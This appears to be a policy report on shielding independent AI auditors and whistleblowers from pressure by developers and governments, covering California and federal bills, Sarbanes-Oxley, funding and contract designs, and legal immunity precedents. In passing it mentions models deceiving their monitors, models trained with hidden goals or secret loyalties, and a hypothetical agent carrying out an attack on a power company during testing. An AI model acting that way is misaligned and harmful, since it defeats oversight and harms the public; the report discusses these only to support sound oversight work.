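On September 18, Newsom issued an executive order moving up some of the agency's deadlines by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and finish the main work on the register by December 1, 2027, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reported.

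According to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download*, Newsom also asked a group of experts to consider proposals including requiring leading developers to have independent auditors on site in their labs and having auditors verify the safety documents that companies already file. On-site auditors would see far more than visitors do, but they would also rely on the company every day for badges, logins and answers. A legal right of access would therefore matter more to them than to auditors who work from outside.

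The recommendations came out on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes them as requiring independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". Such testing would be difficult without a lasting presence inside the company, but the summary doesn't specify that auditors must work on site.

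The experts also wanted the state to license IVOs and to revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They asked the state to consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose their own. That would ease the "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, which Rif Saurous of METR described at a state Senate hearing in October.

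These are recommendations. Lawmakers can introduce bills starting December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but his statement in the CalMatters report did not mention auditors.

### What the federal FRONTIER Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would give auditors a right of access. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would continuously assess the developer's safety practices, including for models used only inside the company, and report at least every six months.

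A developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. If it refused, the US attorney general could ask a court to order compliance and impose a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The developer could impose confidentiality and security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. This would be a large gain over the terms METR negotiated in 2026, under which it could ask OpenAI for more transcripts but couldn't get a court order for them.

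The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer could still dispute findings beforehand, but it couldn't read a finished report and then quietly withdraw, as companies could in METR's pilot. The developer would publish a redacted version, and if federal or state law enforcement officials thought it had removed too much, they could ask the Commerce Department to review the redactions. The bill doesn't give the IVO the right to request this review.

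A separate rule would require a larger group of developers to hire a third party each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It would cover developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. As in California, the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. Developers could restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on their premises. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding.

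The bill would also make IVOs immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This would protect an IVO if victims or their families sued it for missing a danger, but not if a developer sued it over a harsh report or an alleged leak, which is the kind of lawsuit a company could use as a threat.

Like the California laws, the bill doesn't forbid developers to threaten auditors, although an IVO that knowingly left something important out of a report because of a threat would break the law. The bill requires developers to have an IVO but doesn't stop them from replacing one that criticizes them.

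Most of AB 1405 might survive the federal bill's override of state laws, since it imposes duties on auditors rather than developers. California's plan for mandatory testing probably wouldn't survive unless the federal bill's sponsors agree to exempt stricter state laws.

### Can a license become a lever?

SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation, and to consider poor record-keeping, conflicts of interest, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that "reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence of the IVO". These are sensible reasons to drop a bad auditor, but an official or a developer's lobbyist could describe almost any harsh report as evidence that the auditor lacks objectivity.

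AB 1405 protects auditors facing removal from the register better than SB 813 does. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give written reasons and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the decision. SB 813 does not specify notice, a hearing or an appeal, though the agency could include all three in its procedures. Under AB 1405, anyone can file a misconduct report against a registered auditor, including an executive at a company the auditor has just criticized. The agency keeps these reports for ten years after the auditor leaves the register and may share them with other state bodies for enforcement.

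For now, an IVO that lost its designation could keep working, because developers don't have to use an IVO. The danger that an official could take away nearly all of an auditor's clients would become serious if California required audits by licensed IVOs, as the experts proposed. If the state assigned auditors, an official could also punish an auditor just by assigning it nothing for a year.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's license if its methods became obsolete or a model it had verified proved too risky, among other grounds. An IVO could avoid blame for a risky model by showing that it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix, and been ignored, which gives it a strong reason to document problems. The obsolescence ground is more worrying, because an official could call almost any AI method more than a year old obsolete.

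The bill gives developers facing an emergency shutdown order a hearing within weeks and a route to court. It doesn't give a comparable hearing to an IVO about to lose its license, although general federal law usually requires an agency to give a license holder written notice and a chance to comply first. The license would depend on an official appointed by the commerce secretary. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes a request that the department's AI testing unit report informally to the White House. That request is a good reason for the law itself to require written reasons and a quick appeal, though it doesn't show that officials would abuse licensing.

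### How the law protects financial auditors

Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took a different approach from the AI laws, by restraining the audited company. It has four elements:

1. The person who applies the pressure is an officer or director of the company, or someone acting under their direction.
2. The target is an independent accountant engaged in auditing the company's financial statements.
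3. The person acts to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence the accountant.
4. The purpose is to make the financial statements materially misleading.

The SEC put this into effect with a rule in 2003. A person can break the rule even if the pressure fails, as long as they knew or should have known that it could make the statements misleading if it succeeded. When it adopted the rule, the SEC gave examples of conduct that could break it, including offering an auditor a future job, threatening to cancel an engagement because the auditor objects to the company's accounting, and trying to have a partner removed from the audit for the same reason. An AI company could pressure an evaluator in almost the same ways.

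Only the SEC can bring civil cases under section 303, so a threatened auditor cannot sue under it. The SEC can seek fines and bar people from serving as officers or directors of public companies. It has used the rule regularly, usually as one charge among several in an accounting fraud case, and mostly against executives who lied to auditors. In 2014, for example, it accused Steven Neil, a former finance chief of the snack maker Diamond Foods, of misleading the company's auditors about payments to walnut growers in order to hide costs.

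Cases about open threats are rare, possibly because the ban works. But threats are also harder to prove than lies, because a false letter to an auditor stays in the file and a threat made over lunch may leave no record. An auditor that gave in to a threat also has little reason to report it, since it signed off on the misleading accounts.

Another SEC rule may discourage threats at least as much. When a public company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within days and disclose any important disagreements it had with the old auditor in the previous two years. The old auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. A company can still dismiss an auditor for resisting pressure, but investors will question the decision.

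| | Duties of the auditor | Duties of the company | If the company threatens the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Register, stay independent, keep records, don't punish its own staff | None toward the auditor | No penalty |
| SB 813 | Meet the independence criteria, refuse pay that depends on results | None | No penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Get a license, report to the government and the developer together | Hire an auditor, open its records, publish redacted reports | Penalties only if it also denies access or breaks another duty |
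| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 303 | Set by other rules | Don't coerce or mislead the auditor | SEC can seek fines and bans on serving as an officer |

### What an AI version would need

Lawmakers couldn't simply replace "accountant" with "AI auditor" in section 303. That section protects the accuracy of financial statements, which the company writes under detailed accounting standards. In an AI audit, the document that most needs protection is often the auditor's report, and there are few settled standards for judging whether a risk rating of "moderate" is misleading.

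A ban could avoid that difficulty by focusing on the threat. It could prohibit developers, and anyone acting for them, from harming or threatening to harm an auditor, its staff or their associates because of a finding or to change, delay or suppress one. A court would then have to decide only why the company acted, not whether the model was dangerous.

In the earlier example, the developer hinted to an evaluator that next year's access was under discussion. She still refused to lower a rating, and then lost all access. None of the AI laws or bills in the table would penalize the developer's hint. Under the proposed wording, she would have a case, and the developer's failure to offer a factual correction would support it. The law would need to allow real corrections, agreed redactions and decisions unrelated to the finding. It could borrow SB 53's rules on proof, so that once an auditor showed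 that a finding contributed to the cutoff, the company would have to justify it.

If a company expels an auditor partway through an audit, a court order restoring access until the audit ends would often be a much more useful remedy than money. METR took no fee for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, so if OpenAI had expelled METR's team halfway through, METR could have claimed almost no lost income.

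Auditors would also need to be free to describe the pressure. Anthropic's proposal for federal legislation, quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would let evaluators publish concerns about a developer's conduct during the review, as long as they protected confidential information. That would help both auditors who were threatened and those whose emails went unanswered. Requiring developers to announce when and why they changed auditors would protect auditors further.

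The most serious difficulty is that most AI audits are voluntary. A public company can't avoid section 303 by declining to have its accounts audited, but an AI developer that feared being sued by an unhappy evaluator could stop inviting evaluators. A ban on threats would therefore work much better alongside mandatory audits. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a bill that would require the largest developers to have an independent compliance audit each year and to give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs.

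### Objections to safe harbors and registration

Companies can reasonably worry that safe harbors would protect careless testers. A researcher might direct an AI agent at a real power company to test whether it would refuse to attack, and the agent might carry out the attack. A competitor could also use research as a cover for collecting millions of a model's answers to train its own model, or for publishing a way around the model's safeguards on the morning of a launch.

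The conditions Longpre and colleagues propose would exclude much of this, since none of these people followed responsible disclosure rules or acted in good faith. But the company would sometimes have to prove this after the damage was done. Vetting researchers in advance reduces that risk but excludes journalists and independent researchers who have no university to vouch for them. A sensible compromise would be to let anyone run low-risk tests, such as checking a chatbot for political bias, and to require vetting for work on weapons or live computer systems.

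Business groups object to registration for a different reason. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce testified that a register without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber opposes much AI regulation, but the final law partly supports her concern. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". To register, an auditor submits contact details, a description of up to 500 words, any certifications and a standard operating procedure. It must then display its registration number on all its advertising. The state's website will carry a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but customers who see an official number on an advertisement may well assume that it is.

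Registration could also favor large firms over more capable small ones. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules automatically satisfy AB 1405's independence standards, and a big accounting firm already has staff to handle the fees and keep ten years of records. A six-person group that knows how to catch a model deceiving its monitors may have neither the license nor the staff. If companies can choose among registered auditors and courts give weight to the results, the auditors who report the fewest problems may attract the most clients. State standards could correct this, but SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on those standards to include engineers from competing AI companies, which the auditors will be checking.

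## How can audits and reporting channels be organised so that pressing one person gains little?

Most of the laws described so far penalize a company after it has coerced someone. Companies and auditors can also organize an audit so that coercion achieves little. Threatening an evaluator makes sense only if the evaluator can stop a finding from coming out. If two others hold the same evidence and are free to publish it, whoever makes the threat takes on legal and political risk and probably still can't suppress the finding.

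### Three auditors and one finding

Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping a finding secret is worth 100 to a company. Pressing an auditor means a loss of 30 from effort and the risk of exposure, and an auditor under pressure gives in with probability 0.7. With a single auditor, the company's expected gain is 70, which exceeds the loss of 30, so it has reason to apply pressure.

Now suppose three auditors have each confirmed the finding and any of them may publish it, so the company has to silence all three. If each auditor decides independently, the company succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. It would spend 90 for an expected gain of 34. Even if it approached them one at a time and gave up after the first refusal, it would lose about 31 on average.

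| Arrangement | Chance of suppressing the finding |
|---|---|
| One auditor | 0.70 |
| Three independent auditors, any one may publish | 0.34 |
| Three independent auditors, two must agree to publish | 0.78 |
| Three independent auditors, all must agree to publish | 0.97 |
| Three auditors who depend on the same funder or government | Up to 0.70 |

A joint report can be easier to suppress than a single auditor's. If three auditors must all approve it, the company has three chances to find one who will give in. Requiring only two of the three signatures doesn't help either when each auditor is more likely than not to give in. In that case, having several signatories helps only if each may publish a dissent alone.

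The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the auditors have nothing important in common. If all three depend on grants from one foundation, or work under one government, a single threat can reach them all. The chance of suppression then rises toward 0.7, and the company has to make only one threat instead of three. If a shared threat were possible in half of all cases, the chance would be 0.52.

Real auditors differ from this model in ways that mostly help the company. Punishing one may frighten the others. If three auditors examine different subjects, each is the only witness to their own findings. If two give in and publish mild reports, the third looks like an outlier.

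Extra auditors are also expensive and scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that the kind of audit they want for the most advanced developers might cost $1 million or more. They think only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. If each auditor has a 0.7 chance of giving in, it would take seven independent auditors to bring the chance of suppression below 0.1. If other protections cut each auditor's chance of giving in to 0.4, three auditors would bring the chance of suppression down to about 0.06. It is usually more practical to have a few auditors and make each one harder to pressure.

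### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor is easiest to pressure when the company it examines also selects and pays it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes banning pay that depends on the audit's result, barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company, and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers in either direction.

One proposal is for audit firms to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Frontier AI has so few developers that the same limit might be impossible to meet, so AI may need a higher one.

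To break the link between auditor and client, regulators could run a common fund, the industry could pay a levy, or insurers or large business customers could hire the auditors. A levy could be small, such as 0.01% of revenue, which is $1 million a year for a developer with $10 billion in sales. Brundage and colleagues call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026 but don't recommend any one of them, because there is little evidence about which works. They see insurers as natural employers of auditors, since insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. However, an insurer might still prefer to keep a bad finding private and raise the premium.

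A common fund keeps a company from cutting off an auditor's income, but the company could still choose a lenient auditor. A third party could prevent this by assigning the auditor. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems in high-risk American industries. It suggests appointing firms from a pool according to their expertise, and paying outside auditors from a mix of public money and industry fees. In the industries studied, public bodies did more of the auditing where the possible harm was greater and the information more sensitive. The study describes how these industries divide the work but doesn't measure which division catches more problems.

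Better evidence comes from a randomized trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the trial, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their emissions. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment contributed. Re-measuring smoke is also easier than redoing a judgment that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer.

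Fixed terms would remove another source of pressure. An auditor with a single three-year appointment, which the company can end only for serious misconduct, has no renewal to lose. The auditor's funding, computing power and model access should be equally secure. Adan and colleagues count evaluators as fully controlling these resources only if providers can't withdraw them at will during the funded period. In the twelve African projects they studied, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control these resources never achieved more than partial independence. The drawback of a single term is that each new auditor has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

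The auditors could also all come to depend on whoever runs the fund and assigns them, which would push 0.34 back toward 0.7. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit oversight board to set standards, inspect auditors' work and remove bad auditors. To keep one government from capturing the board, they would let several governments appoint and remove its members, and fund it from varied sources. Many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

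Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. Its history shows why they want more than one government involved. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members, and in 2021, a few months after a new president took office, it removed the chairman. Two commissioners objected that replacing members with each new administration would defeat the purpose of their staggered terms. Sharing appointments among governments would reduce this risk, but the United States would have to give other countries a say over who audits its leading companies.

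### Contract terms that make pressure visible

Until a law gives auditors a right of access, even an independently funded auditor needs a contract with the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms for both sides to agree on before an embedded assessment begins. At that stage nobody knows what the assessors will find, so the company can't shape the terms around an unwelcome result.

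Assessors would have the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. If the developer refused a request for more access, it would have to give them a specific reason. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should, like financial auditors, draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good cause. A company would then gain less by withholding a damaging log, because the missing log would count against it.

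Charnock and colleagues want assessors to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Readers would notice a missing report, so a company would have trouble delaying one quietly. The rules on redaction would resemble those in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, and the assessors would have the final say over the text.

Public notice is also useful when a company ends an audit early. In METR's 2026 pilot, companies could leave without anyone learning that they had taken part. Charnock and colleagues discuss a compromise in which the developer could block the findings, but the public would still learn the audit's purpose and dates. They leave it out of their main recommendations because it would let a developer hide bad results. If reluctant developers insisted on the right to block findings, both sides could at least publish a short closing statement. The developer would explain why it had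 stopped, and the assessors would say whether serious concerns remained, without describing them.

A third party could also hold a copy of the findings in escrow and release it only under agreed conditions. Charnock and colleagues mention escrow as a way to keep assessors' notes secure. If an outside law firm held a dated draft of the findings, the company would gain little by confiscating an assessor's laptop, and a regulator could compare a later, milder version with the original. Escrow can't prevent someone from forcing an assessor to disown the findings. The escrow holder could also be pressured, so two holders in different countries would be safer than one.

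Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has a similar drawback, because a hostile company or government can see whom to press. But signing also gives auditors a reason to resist, since giving in could damage their own reputations. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that this requirement improves financial audits, and think AI audits may need it too.

Other terms in Charnock and colleagues' proposal would protect individual assessors. The contract would include a safe harbor for agreed testing and reporting, and preserve assessors' rights to report serious dangers to the authorities. It would bar both the developer and the assessor's own employer from retaliating. Serious concerns would go to a named senior employee and then to the board. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body as a last resort, but they acknowledge that this could make developers less willing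 to host assessors voluntarily.

Developers could offer some protection without a contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers supplement their safe harbors with a public promise not to retaliate against researchers who find weaknesses.

A company can get around strict terms by hiring a more accommodating evaluator. Shared minimum standards make that harder, but only as long as no credible evaluator accepts weaker terms. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, says that it applies the same published principles to every assessment. Those principles build on AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum.

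### Keeping the tests private from the company

A company that can watch an evaluator's tests may learn of a bad result as soon as the evaluator does, and can apply pressure before anyone else knows. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that evaluators need privacy from the companies they test, though mainly to keep the tests valid. If a developer records the questions, they may end up in the training data of its next model, which would then score well without being any safer. Volkswagen's engineers knew the official emissions test well enough to write software that recognized it and cut emissions only during the test.

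Bucknall and colleagues define a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs some information that the other wants to keep private. For example, the company wants to hide its training methods, which the evaluator needs to interpret a result. The evaluator wants to hide its questions, but the company wants proof that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits.

Evaluators usually can't keep their tests secret from the developer, because they mostly send them through an interface that the developer runs and can record. Some developers offer not to keep the data, but an evaluator may have no way to verify that. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test ran OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions to avoid exposing their fully private set.

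One remedy is a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' information and passes on only what each needs, though the company would have to accept that loss of control. Another is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that hides what runs inside it. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

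Anthropic has given a reason for evaluators to tell companies more about their methods. After METR's predecessor tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behavior if they had known more about how the evaluators worked. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can provide much of that help by giving evaluators more access and information. Evaluators who kept their methods private would sometimes waste time rediscovering what the company already knew, but they would be more independent.

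Embedded assessments make the problem worse. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops and activity logs as protection against theft, but the company could also use these to see which files an assessor had opened. A reasonable compromise would be for an outside body to hold the logs and open them only if there were signs of a breach.

### Insiders who don't have to go first

A company that has silenced its auditors may still be reported by its own staff. AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees* cites a 2007 PricewaterhouseCoopers study in which whistleblowers detected 43% of fraud at private corporations and professional auditors detected 19%. Corporate fraud is only loosely comparable to AI safety, but the study suggests that staff reports matter as a second source of evidence.

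Anonymous channels protect insiders because a company can't dismiss someone it can't identify. They offer less protection in a small team, where a manager who knows that only four people saw a log can suspect all four. Anonymity also makes a report harder to check, because the recipient can't easily judge the sender's expertise or motives and may have no way to ask follow-up questions.

Employees who aren't sure they have seen a real danger can get technical advice before reporting it. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes a service in which they send a question containing no confidential information through a tool based on Tor, a network that hides who is connecting. AIWI and the employee choose independent experts, who answer without learning who asked. An expert can probably say whether switching off a certain kind of monitor is normally dangerous, but not whether it was dangerous in this case.

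If the answers don't settle the matter, AIWI refers the employee to specialized lawyers and can later introduce the experts to them. It recommends consulting a lawyer early, because legal privilege can protect those conversations from a subpoena.

Psst.org, a nonprofit for tech workers, tries to help people avoid speaking up alone. Employees can put an encrypted report in its online "safe" and tag it with their employer, department and type of concern. If they choose to wait for others, Psst's lawyers compare the tags and decrypt the reports only when they find a match. The company would then face several reporters at once.

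GIJN, a network of investigative journalism groups, reported that Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, 55 of them through a trial version of the safe. These numbers don't show how often the lawyers found a match, and an employee whose colleagues stay silent might never get one. A match also means little if outsiders can submit made-up reports. *Selfhood in the Shadows*, from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, describes work with Psst on letting people prove that they belong to an organization without revealing who they are.

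Reporters may give in to pressure because they run out of money. AIWI says legal fees in retaliation cases commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000. A company that expects a former engineer to run out of money has a reason to prolong the case, and a defense fund removes that reason. AIWI lists three organizations that offer free legal advice and grants: Psst, The Signals Network and LASST. Psst and The Signals Network can also help with living expenses and security. LASST, an American legal nonprofit, pays only legal costs in the United States, but AIWI's *LASST* says it also supports contractors and reporters' family members. Each fund chooses its own cases, so nobody can count on a grant. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked the LASST fund as inactive in April 2026. AIWI last updated its list in November 2025, so anyone who needs the fund would need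 to check whether it still operates.

AIWI advises people to approach one organization at a time and not to tell too many people about their case. This is the opposite of what the three-auditor example implies, but it makes sense for insiders. A company already knows who its auditors are, whereas an engineer who confides in three groups gives the company three more ways to identify her.

Companies can make their own channels easier to trust by publishing their rules. OpenAI was the first major AI company to do so, in October 2024, according to Transformer, and Anthropic followed. AIWI's table *AI Companies* lists no public policy for xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind or Mistral, though it also still lists Anthropic's as unpublished. None of the six companies in the table disclosed how its reporting system worked in practice.

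A published policy can still be weak. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), OpenAI scored 10 for making its policy accessible but only 3 for the range of people it protected. Google scored 2 and 10 on the same measures. Overall, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each averaged just under 5, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Publishing a policy at least lets employees find its gaps before they rely on it.

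### More people, more leaks

Every extra auditor, signatory and escrow holder could leak a company's secrets. In another invented example, each person with access has a 2% chance of leaking something in a given year, so a team of six has an 11% chance of at least one leak, and three such teams have a 30% chance. A leak would also make coercion easier to disguise, because the company would have a real breach to investigate and more people to suspect.

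Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing the most sensitive information among different auditors. This limits what any one person can leak, but it can leave each piece of evidence with a single witness, who then becomes a target for pressure. It would be safer for people from two organizations to see the evidence behind any serious finding, and for everyone else to receive a summary.

If the publication date is set in advance, a report might describe a weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet, or explain too much about how a model helped with a weapon. The auditor could publish the verdict on that date and withhold the dangerous details. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, and an arbitrator could settle disputes about what to redact, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

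Automatic release from escrow needs even more care. If a law firm had to post the full file online whenever an auditor disappeared, someone who wanted the file could get it by making the auditor disappear. The firm should instead send the file to a few people, chosen in advance, who are qualified to handle it.

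## What could protect an auditor or reporter from a government?

An engineer whose company dismisses her illegally can go to court, and the state will enforce the ruling if the company ignores it. When the state is applying the pressure, she has to persuade one part of it to restrain another, or look for help abroad. Independent courts and legislatures can sometimes restrain a government. International law gives some UN experts and weapons inspectors immunity from arrest and lawsuits. A treaty on AI could oblige governments to protect auditors, reporters and their families, but so far such a treaty exists only as a draft.

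### When officials lean on someone else

In 2018 Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. After a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school, she urged companies to reconsider doing business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), which opposes gun control. The NRA alleged that she also told executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would go easy on unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. Her department had found real violations in insurance sold through the NRA, and three of the NRA's insurance partners paid fines.

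The NRA sued, and in 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let its free speech claim go ahead in *NRA v. Vullo*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials may criticize a group and urge others to shun it, but may not threaten regulatory action to make others punish or suppress its speech. Such a threat was not excusable just because the violations were real. To tell persuasion from coercion, the justices looked at Vullo's power over the companies, her wording and tone, whether the companies felt threatened, and whether she mentioned bad consequences.

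An official could silence an AI evaluator in the same indirect way. For example, an official who handles chip export licenses might tell a developer that its applications would move faster if it stopped hosting a certain evaluator. Under *Vullo*, the evaluator could sue the official even if the two had never spoken and the developer's applications had real defects.

The evaluator would have to find out why it had lost access and then prove it. A developer that has given in to an official has little reason to testify against that official. In a 2026 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman recall the lawsuit over the Biden administration's pressure on social media platforms to remove posts. An appeals court found unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. They had not shown that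 officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible for the harm.

Winning money is harder still. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. An official who did the same thing today would have more trouble using that defense. *Vullo* also does not protect some evaluators. Government employees generally have no free speech protection for what they write as part of their job, so a tester at CAISI, the US government's AI testing unit, could not use *Vullo* to get a report published. Foreign organizations working abroad have no First Amendment rights.

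### An evaluator outside the executive branch

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own team to test AI models. They are mainly worried about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to favor a particular person or group without telling its users. Executive agencies have good reason to look for a model that secretly favors its developer or a foreign power, but not for one that favors their own leaders. The executive branch also awards contracts, controls chip exports and can bring antitrust cases, so a developer might bias a model to please officials even if they never asked for it.

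The team could sit in an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. It would have legal authority to test the models that government offices use, and would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Until it exists, Dillingham and colleagues want independent researchers to test the commercial versions of these models. Once outside testing is normal, they argue, shutting evaluators out will be more visible and cause more backlash.

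Their reasoning applies equally to a safety finding that embarrasses the president. When the White House told CAISI to stop publishing in June 2026, the unit had to obey. A congressional evaluator could have kept publishing, but it would need more access to a model than the ability to question it. Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Only auditors with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team limited to questioning the model failed.

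Moving an evaluator out of the executive branch also exposes it to Congress, which closed the Office of Technology Assessment by cutting off its funding. A majority loyal to the president could do the same to a new evaluator. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a single 15-year term, and Congress can remove them only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specified causes. Similar protections would suit the head of an AI evaluator. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so the evaluator could publish a warning but not order a company to withdraw a model. These protections also wouldn't help in a country whose legislature and courts answer to the same leader as its police.

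### Immunity for UN experts

Functional immunity protects people from arrest or lawsuits over what they do in an official role. A 1946 convention gives it to the UN's "experts on missions", people who are not on its staff but carry out a task for it. Under Section 22, states may not arrest or detain these experts during the mission, seize their baggage or interfere with their papers. The experts may write to the UN in code or by courier. Nobody may sue or prosecute them for what they said, wrote or did as part of the mission, even after it ends.

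Romania tested these rules in its treatment of Dumitru Mazilu, one of its own nationals. In 1985 a UN human rights body asked Mazilu, a member whom Romania had nominated, to write a report on human rights and young people. The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22* (1989) describes what followed. Mazilu missed the body's 1987 session, and Romania said he had had a heart attack. He then wrote to the UN that the authorities were refusing him a travel permit, that a foreign ministry commission had asked him to give up the report, and that he and his family were under strong pressure. In August 1988 the UN sent telegrams inviting him to Geneva, but they did not reach him, and the UN's office in Bucharest could not find him.

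Romania replied that this was an internal matter between a citizen and his government. It argued that people who wrote occasional reports were not experts on missions. It also argued that an expert's immunity began only when he set off on a journey for the mission, but the government would not let this citizen travel.

The International Court of Justice unanimously rejected Romania's position in December 1989. The judges held that a mission need not involve travel, and that experts can invoke Section 22 against their own state unless that state has made a valid reservation to it. The convention expressly denies national representatives immunity from their own governments, but it has no such exception for experts. The judges also held that the UN should decide whether to keep him on given his health.

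The opinion had less force than this suggests. The UN had asked only whether Section 22 applied to Mazilu, so the judges did not rule on whether Romania had violated it. Romania had also opted out of the clause that makes such opinions binding, as China has. Mazilu had already got his report to the UN, which circulated it that July. Romania's dictatorship fell a week after the opinion, so nobody knows whether it would have complied.

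As the UN's expert on the independence of judges, the Malaysian lawyer Param Cumaraswamy gave a magazine interview about Malaysia's courts. Companies and others sued him there for defamation, seeking a total of more than $100 million. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, certified that Cumaraswamy had spoken as part of his mission, but the Malaysian courts let the first case continue. In April 1999 the International Court of Justice decided by fourteen votes to one that he was immune, according to the press release reproduced in Kentucky YMCA's *Advisory Case ICJ KUNA 2020* (2020).

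The judges said that Malaysia should have told its courts about Annan's finding, and that the courts should have decided on immunity before anything else. The courts could depart from the finding only for the most compelling reasons. Malaysia also had to ensure that Cumaraswamy bore none of the costs its courts imposed on him. This procedure would help an AI auditor a good deal, because the organization that sent her would be the first to judge whether she was doing her job.

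The 40 members of the scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 may already have this protection. They serve in a personal capacity, and the judges in the Mazilu opinion noted that the UN treats members of such bodies as experts on missions. But the panel assesses research and does not inspect companies. Staff at METR or Apollo would qualify only if the UN gave them a task.

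### How states treat weapons inspectors

Arms control treaties protect inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have the same protection from arrest and detention as diplomats. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, have much the same rights as UN experts.

When two states inspect each other, each has a further reason to treat the other's inspectors well. From 1988, under a treaty banning certain missiles, American inspectors watched every truck that left a Soviet missile factory. Thirty of them lived beside the factory, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Each government could expect that if it mistreated its guests, its own people would be mistreated in return.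 International agencies and private auditors lack this protection because they host none of the government's people.

Iran's treatment of nuclear inspectors shows that a state can obstruct and intimidate inspectors despite their immunity. In October 2019 Iranian officials stopped an IAEA inspector at the Natanz enrichment plant, claiming she had set off an explosives detector. They briefly prevented her from leaving the country and canceled her accreditation. The agency disputed the claim and called her treatment unacceptable. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and a hardline Iranian newspaper called for the execution of the agency's head, Rafael Grossi.

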